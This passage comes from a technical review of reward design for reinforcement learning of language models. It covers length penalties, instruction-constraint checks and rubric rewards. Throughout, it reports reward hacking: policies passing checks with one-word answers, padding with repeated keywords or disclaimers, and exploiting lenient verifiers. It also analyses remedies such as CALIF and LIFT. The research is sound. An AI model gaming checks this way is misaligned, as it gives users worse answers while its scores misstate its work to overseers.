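| Accuracy, format and length | 44.52 | 24.08 | 68.00 | 47.11 | 31.56 | 43.05 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the accuracy score, and the format term added about half a point. The length term raised MathVerse scores by 2.64 points but lowered MATH-Vision scores by 1.84, and the mean did not improve. The final MMMU score was slightly lower than before training.

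Gulhane and Indurthi present the length term more favourably because they focus on mathematics. They report that it increased the relative gain on the three mathematics benchmarks from 14.8 to 16.0 per cent, which raised the average score by about half a point, from 45.07 to 45.53. The results are averages of three runs with no measure of how much the runs differed, so it's hard to tell whether a change of this size is real. The score rose more on MathVerse but fell on MATH-Vision, so it's difficult to argue that the term improves mathematical reasoning in general.

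The evidence for combining rules with a reward model is better, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Using the reward model for every question gave a mean of 41.35, and using rules where possible and text similarity for the remaining questions gave 41.93. The combination of rules and the reward model is listed with a mean of 43.06, but all five of its scores are the same as those in the accuracy-and-format row above, so this figure may include the format term. Without that term, its mean was 42.52. If the two alternatives had no format term either, the advantage over using only the reward model is 1.2 points instead of 1.7.

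The full recipe also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's mean score from 46.11 to 47.79. One table lists these two numbers as the model's MMMU scores, but the main results show its MMMU score falling from 52.56 to 51.56. The experiment did not test the length term separately, so we can't tell from it whether the term helps larger models.

### Does HARMO's penalty control verbosity?

Gulhane and Indurthi claim that the length penalty controls verbosity and stabilises training. The first claim doesn't fit the penalty's rule, because correct and wrong answers can both run to the token limit without losing reward. The only direct incentive is to make short wrong answers longer.

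Responses might still get shorter during training, but that alone would not show that the length term was responsible, because a policy can also write less when it stops repeating itself. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) found opposite trends in response length in two model families. Gemma models started with very short responses and wrote more as training rewarded longer reasoning, while Qwen Math models started with repetitive responses and learned to cut the repetition.

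The loss can shorten responses too, because dividing by response length favours the shorter of two correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a policy with high accuracy should therefore drift towards shorter responses. The effect is fairly small in GRPO, where the contributions of good and bad rollouts to the update roughly balance. It is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses, because good rollouts dominate the update after clipping. To show that HARMO's length term reduces verbosity, a developer would need to compare runs with and without it, measuring response length separately for correct and wrong answers.

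A penalty that does target verbosity can use the same reference length in the opposite way. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) penalises only correct answers, and only when they exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 50 tokens, only the 200-token answer in the example would lose reward. The penalty also applies only once accuracy is improving steadily. On a logic task, this method cut the average response length over training by 40 per cent while performance rose by 14 points. In mathematics, it cut length by 33 per cent without reducing performance.

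### Does it stabilise training?

HARMO's rule could help prevent a collapse into short answers, but the benchmark scores don't test this because they measure only the finished models. Evidence of stability would come from tracking accuracy, length and entropy throughout training, or from comparing how often runs fail with and without the rule.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* seems at first to be evidence against HARMO, because methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers consistently collapsed into short responses, while methods that used only a fixed length threshold stayed largely stable. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of which wrong answers the continuous penalty hit hardest. Its printed reward subtracts

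$$\beta\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

from a wrong answer of $\ell$ tokens, where $L$ is the token limit. If $L$ is 4,000 and $\beta$ is 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.075 and one of 3,000 tokens loses only 0.025. This penalises short wrong answers more, as HARMO does. But the mathematical explanation of the collapse assumes a penalty of $\beta\ell$, which grows with length.

The results fit the printed formula better. The paper states that larger weights generally speed up the shortening, but the run with a weight of 0.10 had longer responses than the run with 0.01 at every checkpoint. It also collapsed later, at step 1,000 instead of step 600:

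| Step | Tokens, weight 0.01 | Tokens, weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,666 | 5,111 |
| 400 | 2,879 | 3,874 |
| 600 | 1,598 | 2,912 |
| 800 | 1,005 | 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 881 | 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 901 | 1,453 |

If the printed formula is right, a likely cause of the collapse is the bonus for short correct answers, which had a weight of 0.3 in all these runs. The penalty on short wrong answers may have slowed the shortening but been too weak to stop it. HARMO has no bonus for short correct answers, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a step the paper's explanation depends on. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect HARMO to collapse, and at most weak support for the idea that penalising short wrong answers delays a collapse. With only one run at each nonzero weight, the differences could also be due to chance.

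### Penalising answers that outgrow the reasoning

Zeng and colleagues faced the opposite problem when they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, hoping they would learn to reason on everyday requests as well as on mathematics. On everyday requests, the final answers kept getting longer while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The reward model favoured long answers, so the policy could raise its reward without reasoning more.

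Their recipe uses different rewards for the two kinds of task. In mathematics and science, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one −1, and the correct format adds 0.5. There is no length term. On general requests, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B gives a score between −5 and 5, and the total is

$$R = R_{\text{model}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 2\,(R_{\text{gap}} + R_{\text{answer}}).$$

The last two terms limit length. If $a$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $d$ is that length minus the length of the reasoning, they are

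$$R_{\text{gap}}=\begin{cases}0 & d\le 512\\[2pt] \dfrac{512-d}{1536} & 512<d\le 2048\\[6pt] -1 & d>2048\end{cases}
\qquad
R_{\text{answer}}=\begin{cases}0 & a\le 1024\\ -0.00025\,a & 1024<a\le 4096\\ -1 & a>4096.\end{cases}$$

The gap term has the same shape as DAPO's soft penalty, but depends on how far the answer outgrows the reasoning instead of on total length. These examples show how the two terms work together:

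| Reasoning (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | Gap term | Answer term | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 1,500 | −0.45 | −0.38 | −1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 3,000 | −1 | −0.75 | −3.50 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.50 |

A policy that writes a 1,500-token answer can recover 0.9 points by reasoning for 1,000 tokens instead of 300. This is the intended incentive, but the term only counts tokens, so padded reasoning earns as much as useful reasoning. The answer term also has an abrupt step, deducting nothing at 1,024 tokens and 0.51 points after weighting at 1,025.

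Zeng and colleagues tested the penalty by training Qwen3-8B-Base with and without it. Without it, answers to general requests grew quickly while the reasoning barely changed. With it, both grew together and the answers were shorter on average. The penalty therefore changed how the policy divided its text between reasoning and answer. But they report only length for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the answers got better or the extra reasoning was useful. They also switched both length terms on and off together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

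### When the penalty was not enough

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the length penalty but trained only on general requests. Both the reasoning and the answers grew sharply after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at about 150 steps because of reward hacking. The formula may explain why this happened. If reasoning and answers grow together, the gap term stays at zero, and the answer term deducts at most about 2 points because it stops increasing beyond 4,096 tokens. The reward model's scale spans 10 points, so a longer answer could gain more from the reward model than it loses to the penalty.

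Growth was much steadier when training included mathematics and science, which made up almost 90 per cent of the prompts. Correctness decides the reward on those prompts, so padding an answer doesn't raise it. The researchers also raised the maximum context length gradually, from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens, to prevent sudden growth. The stability of the full recipe therefore can't be credited to the length penalty alone.

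Mixing the tasks also improved general conversation. After 450 steps, a model trained on both kinds of task scored 84.8 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 71.5 for a model trained only on mathematics and science. The two models were within 1 point of each other on MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The final 8B model scored 86.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 79.6 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version with its reasoning mode off. These results support the recipe as a whole but provide little evidence about the length penalty.

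*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports more useful measurements of the same failure, covering both length and quality. Training Qwen3-8B on a reward model with standard GRPO increased its average Arena-Hard response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's own method, which rescales the reward according to length within the group, raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average response at 1,178 tokens. At least in this setting, most of the extra length was unnecessary for a higher score.

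### Choosing a direction

HARMO's rule addresses wrong answers that stop too soon, although its stated goal is to control verbosity. Zeng and colleagues first found which part of the response was growing and then designed a penalty for it. Their approach is a better way to choose a length term, though their experiments don't establish how much the term improved the answers.

The failure depends on the rest of the reward as well as on the starting model. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. With rewards based only on the final answer, its reasoning shrank almost to nothing. With an added rubric reward but no length penalty, it kept growing, because longer reasoning could satisfy more criteria. The full reward also included

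$$1-\frac{|o|}{L},$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ a reference length. This term favours shorter reasoning whether the answer is right or wrong, and it kept length stable by working against the rubric reward. Without the rubric, the same term would have added to the pressure that was already making the reasoning disappear.

A developer can look for these patterns in a short run without a length term, measuring length separately for correct and wrong answers, and for the reasoning and the final answer. If wrong answers end before the policy has worked through the problem, a penalty on short wrong answers is worth testing. If correct answers get longer without accuracy improving, the penalty should apply to long correct answers instead. The measurements need repeating whenever another part of the reward changes, since adding a rubric can make a policy that wrote too little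 write too much.

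## Passing instruction checks without answering the request

A policy can stop answering properly even when its reward has no length term. The "exactly five numbers" response that Yoon and colleagues report came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without that constraint, the model explained the topic, and three language-model judges scored the explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the constraint, the average dropped to 2.00, but the response still got full credit because the program checked only the constraint.

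Many constraints are easiest to satisfy in very few words. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, and a policy trained on constraint checks answered only "config". Writing more would have risked breaking the limit without increasing the reward.

When a constraint sets a minimum length, the same incentive leads to padding. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the policy had to answer a question about a flower shop's profits in at least 972 words and include several keywords. It padded the response by repeating the keywords in bold.

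### What training on the checks does to answers

Yoon and colleagues measured the effect in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained each with GRPO on about 95,000 prompts, rewarding the share of constraints met. They then measured constraint satisfaction on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. The last row of the table shows their remedy, CALIF, which adds a bonus based on how likely the response is given the request alone.

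| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the checks alone lowered quality in every setting. Prompts that constrained individual words, which were hardest for the starting models, showed the largest gain in constraint satisfaction and the largest loss of quality. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, the average response from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 to 152 tokens.

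Released models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from the open OLMo 3 family, taken before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. That training stage also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't show that constraint checks caused the decline. The five controlled runs are better evidence on whether they did.

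Among frontier models, too, those that satisfy more constraints tend to give worse answers. This affects public rankings because Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

Language models produced all these quality scores, and two features of the judging could exaggerate the decline. First, the judge rates the response against the request with the constraints removed. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best such summary will read oddly, so a policy that obeys more constraints may lose some quality because it is following instructions. Second, the judge's instructions list depth as a criterion, which may favour longer responses.

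The first problem can't explain the whole decline. On prompts where the policy passed the checks both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points on average, even though the starting model had already passed with better answers. On prompts that went from failing to passing, it fell by 2.05 points. A judge's preference for length could explain part of both drops, but it could hardly explain the low score of an answer like "config".

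### Checking the answer as well as the constraints

An obvious remedy is to add a reward for answering the request. Pyatkin and colleagues used a general reward model trained on human preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

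The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. For a prompt with one constraint worth 1 point, a good response that meets it gets 2, a poor response that meets it gets 0.5, and any response that breaks it gets 0. The results for Tülu 3 8B were:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
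| Checks and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward avoided most of the loss in general conversation, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The mixed run used 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

A stricter version gives no credit for meeting constraints unless the response also does what the user wanted. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether it does, and gives a reward of 1 only if the response passes both that judgement and the constraint checks.

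To measure shortcuts, the researchers wrote trap prompts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the pattern "<<title>>", which a policy can copy without writing a title. A program checks the responses for copied placeholders, dummy lists and pointless repetition. The program's results don't affect the reward, so training gives the policy no direct incentive to evade it. However, the program can catch only the shortcuts the researchers thought of.

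Guo and colleagues report that the intent check reduced the rate of shortcuts from 14.5 to 7.6 per cent, while training on programmatic checks alone raised the rate to as high as 65.7 per cent. A policy trained without the intent check took many more shortcuts than the best model trained with it, but scored higher on IFEval (90.0 compared with 87.4).

A general quality reward can't simply replace the constraint checks, because it may not penalise responses that break explicit format instructions. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. With each of three learned reward models, its score on GSM8K fell from 32.0 per cent to zero. The GSM8K prompts required four hash signs before the final answer, but the policies put the answer in a box, as the prompts from another mathematics dataset required. On that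 dataset their scores rose from 19.8 to between 35.8 and 72.6 per cent, so they had not lost the ability to solve problems.

Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, although they don't show that the boxed format earned a higher reward. A simpler explanation is that the reward models scored both formats about equally, so training did not push the policy to keep them separate.

Using GPT-5 as the judge avoided this collapse but led to longer outputs. Feng and colleagues put the increase at 30 per cent relative to policies trained partly on rule-based rewards, but their own averages show a larger gap:

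| Reward for Qwen3-8B | Average output length |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 1,462 |
| Rewards chosen by hand for each task | 693 |
| RLAR | 986 |

The policy trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 48 per cent longer than the policy trained with RLAR, the paper's own method, and more than twice as long as policies trained on hand-chosen rewards. RLAR uses language-model agents to find a suitable reward model or write a checking program for each prompt. The RLAR policy scored 93.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 92.0 for the GPT-5 policy. The GPT-5 policy scored higher in general conversation, with 78.3 against 74.8, but GPT-5 also graded that test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra text made the answers more useful.

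### Why rewarding likely answers leads to repetition

Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal of quality that needs no judge. With $x$ as the request, $c$ as the constraints and $y$ as the response, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

The last term is the same for every response. The constraint checks stand in for the first term, but the usual reward leaves out the second, which is the likelihood of the response given the request alone. For example, the one-word reply "config" is very unlikely when someone asks what a function does.

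They measure this likelihood with the frozen starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as an average per token:

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, training on constraint checks lowered the average log-probability per token from −1.50 to −5.91, which corresponds to a drop in typical token probability from about 22 to 0.3 per cent.

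The simplest approach is to add a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ whenever a response meets at least one constraint. With this bonus, the average log-likelihood of Qwen3-1.7B's responses rose to −0.68, but their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. The text also became repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 0.713 to 0.177.

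Repetition raises a response's average log-probability because a language model can predict a phrase more easily once it has appeared several times. Suppose a response starts with 100 ordinary tokens whose log-probabilities average −1.5. If the policy then adds 900 tokens of a repeated phrase at −0.1 each, the average rises to −0.24, although the answer is no better. The bonus is small, but GRPO's normalisation enlarges it whenever the rollouts in a group all pass the same checks.

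### How CALIF limits the likelihood reward

CALIF rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. It works as follows:

1. Before training, sample one response from the starting model to the request with its constraints, and another to the request alone.
2. Compute the likelihood of both given the request alone. The constrained response sets the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained one the upper bound, $\ell_1$.
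3. During training, compute the likelihood $\ell$ of each rollout in the same way.
4. If $\ell$ is below the lower bound, keep the reward from the constraint checks unchanged.
5. If $\ell$ is between the bounds and the response meets at least one constraint, add a bonus of 0.1.
6. If $\ell$ is above the upper bound, set the whole reward to zero.

When the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, no response can earn the bonus, but the cut-off still applies.

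One of the test prompts asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The policy trained only on constraint checks wrote the markers and the four names without any definitions. It passed, with a quality score of 1. The CALIF policy also passed but defined each term, and scored 6. To see how the rule treats such responses, suppose the bounds are −2 and −1:

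| Response | Passes the check? | Likelihood | Checks only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | Yes | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Definitions | Yes | −1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Definitions without the markers | No | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Markers and a repeated phrase | Yes | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |

If these four responses form a group, CALIF gives the bare names an advantage of +0.90 and the definitions +1.09, so training still reinforces the bare names. Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward would give the bare names an advantage of −0.33 if the reward model scored only the two sets of definitions above the threshold.

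CALIF's bonus matters more when every response passes. If all four responses pass, but two give definitions and two give only names, their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the size of the bonus. This may explain why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus size Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

### What CALIF gains and costs

CALIF kept average quality at 4.59, slightly above the starting models' 4.51. It raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, to 34.64 per cent. Training with the checks alone raised it by a further 10.3 points, so a developer who uses CALIF gives up more than half of that larger gain.

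GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two kinds of trained policy directly, preferring CALIF's response in 1,065 of 1,500 pairs and the checks-only policy's response in 222. On three benchmarks that use rubrics to judge instruction following, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the checks-only policy did so in 14. The checks-only policy beat CALIF in four comparisons, all on format.

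Tests with Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show that both bounds are necessary:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

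The cut-off probably causes some of the loss in constraint satisfaction. The upper bound comes from a single random response, so a second response from the starting model to the same request would exceed it about half the time. A good rollout can get zero just because the bound was low. When the researchers set a wider range using eight samples per bound, constraint satisfaction rose to 30.7 per cent and quality stayed at 4.00.

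A stronger KL penalty was not a good substitute, because a penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.0 per cent, barely above the starting model's.

The comparison with language-model judges is closer. Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood range with a bonus for responses that a judge scored above its average. With Tülu 3 8B and a 30-billion-parameter judge, this bonus led to lower constraint satisfaction than CALIF (26.9 per cent against 29.8) but higher quality (5.43 against 5.23). Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward reached 30 on IFBench from the same starting model, though with different training settings.

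CALIF's clearest advantage is therefore that it adds little compute, since it needs no separate judge and at most one extra pass through a model that training already keeps in memory. Its main limitation is that it treats the starting model's answer as the standard. If that model answers a request badly, the likelihood range can reward the policy for continuing to answer it badly.

### Putting the content into the constraints

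Another option is to write tasks whose constraints also cover the content. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIFT-Train, a set of about 34,000 training examples in which the policy writes a document on a given topic. Most tasks supply an outline and attach each constraint to one section. For example, the history section of a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships has to explain the competition's origins and significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A language model judges the first two requirements, and programs check the last two.

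The researchers compared this with IFTrain, Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each with GRPO and tracked responses to held-out prompts. On IFTrain, a response got a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and almost nothing otherwise. The median response length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38 per cent of responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution with no word repeated more than four times, the policy wrote only "China" and got the full reward.

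With LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. Longer responses are expected because LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, but the lack of any collapse in length is still informative.

Responses also did not collapse when Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version without outlines, in which every constraint applied to the whole response, as in IFTrain. Attaching constraints to sections therefore doesn't seem to have prevented the collapse. The version without outlines still had content constraints, which suggests that they prevented it, although the topics also differed from IFTrain's.

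Attaching constraints to sections helps the judge catch failures. People labelled 305 decisions and found that the response had failed the criterion in 78 of them. The judge wrongly accepted 68 of these failures when given the whole document and 45 when given only the relevant section. That is still more than half of the failures in this sample, so a policy could earn credit for poor content.

Another gap is in the scoring formula, which gives 10 per cent of the score for following the outline and divides the other 90 per cent equally among the remaining constraints. In the ice hockey example, two of the section's four constraints concern only language and word count. If every section had the same balance, a response that followed the outline and met only the constraints checked by programs would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Goldstein and colleagues state that such a response would score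 close to zero. A response with real content would still score higher, but by a smaller margin than they suggest.

LIFT-Train also taught the policy little about other kinds of constraint. The table gives scores after 180 steps, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
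| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Nearly all of its improvement was on LIFT-Bench, which comes from the same generator and uses the same judge as the training reward. On the two outside benchmarks that also test content, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, it gained less than 1 point, while IFTrain lost between 0.8 and 1.8 points. A developer who needs precise control over word counts and formats would still have to train on those constraints and include some reward for answering the question.

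## How rewards for coverage produce longer answers

Criteria about content can prevent the empty answers described in the previous section, but they can also encourage overly long ones. If a response earns credit for each thing it mentions and loses little for extra text, a policy can raise its score by mentioning more.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. One answer tells them to blot the stain without rubbing and then rinse it with cold water. Another gives the same advice, lists several cleaning products, suggests testing them on a hidden corner and mentions the care label. It then recommends drying the patch with a hot iron, which can set whatever is left of the stain. A rubric might score the two answers like this:

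| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot and not rub | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to rinse with cold water | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a cleaning product | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests testing on a hidden area | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the care label | 1 | No | Yes |
| Contains no harmful advice | 1 | Yes | No |

The short answer scores 0.6 and the padded one 0.9. The three extra mentions add 4 points, while the advice that could ruin the tablecloth subtracts 1. A response can lose that point only once, so further harmful suggestions don't lower its score.

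The policy normally doesn't see the rubric during training, so it has to guess what the rubric contains. Suppose an added sentence has probability $p$ of meeting a new criterion that carries a share $w$ of the total weight, and probability $q$ of breaking a criterion with a share $v$. The sentence then changes the expected reward by

$$pw - qv.$$

If the two criteria each carry a tenth of the weight, a sentence with a 20 per cent chance of earning credit and a 5 per cent chance of losing it adds 0.015 to the reward on average. The gain is small, but a response with thirty such sentences will usually score higher than one with five.

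Real rubrics can reward far more than the question needs. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from RubricHub, a large set of automatically generated rubrics. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation, and one sentence could answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria, including a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two uses of each of two technical names for the injury. Two other criteria reward a brief answer that keeps to the age range.

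### Undeserved credit from the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric reward can rise without the answers improving. The verifier may give credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure verifier errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

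Their exploitation rate looks only at what the policy has just learned to get credit for. For each criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training verifier gives credit now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the rate over all the test prompts is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

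If the verifier gives ten new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent. The next table shows the results and the growth in response length. The last row gives the change in overall quality, which the judge rates from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| | Medical, weak verifier | Medical, strong verifier | Science, weak verifier | Science, strong verifier |
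|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate (%) | 39 rising to 65 | 15 to 21 | 63 rising to 75 | 19 to 28 |
| Final length relative to the start | 4.1× | 2.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Change in quality without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. In medical runs with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

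The rate can rise even if the number of undeserved credits stays constant, because the policy earns fewer deserved ones as it runs out of real improvements. Small random changes between checkpoints also count as new credits when a criterion goes from pass to fail and back.

The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits that the strong verifier gave. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' pass and fail decisions about as well as the panel members did, all scoring about 80 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

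The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the response met only part of a criterion, for example by giving a recommendation without the required comparison. In 35 per cent, the verifier inferred something the response never stated, or gave credit despite a missing explanation. In the other 29 per cent, it gave credit for a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These errors make coverage easier to achieve, because a policy can get credit for naming a subject without explaining it correctly. The strong verifier made about one-seventh as many errors, with similar proportions of each kind.

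Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports a quarter. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Asking three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's system prompt, sample responses, and then measure how likely the same responses are with and without the rubric. With $\ell$ as the average log-probability per token, the gap is

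$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x, C)}\big[\ell(y\mid x) - \ell(y\mid x, C)\big].$$

The gap is usually negative, because a response written to fit a rubric is less likely when the rubric isn't in the policy's context. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the training reward showed no sign that training should stop. In the medical runs with three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 per cent in panel reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent, so using the gap brought only a modest improvement.

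The same experiment suggests a possible reason for padding. The panel gave the untrained model's responses 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the latter score above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but only when it could see them. Without the rubric, a model may meet more of the criteria by covering more of what the rubric might contain, which makes its answers longer.

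The gap and the exploitation rate are both measured against the rubric, so neither can show what the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse according to judges without the rubric.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The disagreement was largest in medicine. In the run with the strong verifier, the three frontier models used as judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column repeats the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

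| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical test prompts, only completeness improved, and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

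The weights in the rubrics help explain this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, had 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that require the response to be correct or to avoid something had 8.6 per cent. The researchers point out that listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

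During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. After weighting, the first change adds about 13 points to the rubric score and the second subtracts less than 0.2. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, so it is an especially easy way to earn credit. Specific factual claims, which carried almost half the weight, rose from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

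Rewards for coverage are a plausible explanation for longer answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues state that they have not established a causal link. When they compared checkpoints on the same prompt, the correlation between length and the share of criteria met was 0.53 for presence-based criteria and about zero for the others. Comparing within prompts controls for question difficulty but not for training time, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will be correlated. A better test would train on the same prompts with much more weight on correctness and relevance, and check whether responses still grow. It would also need repeated runs, since each setting had only one.

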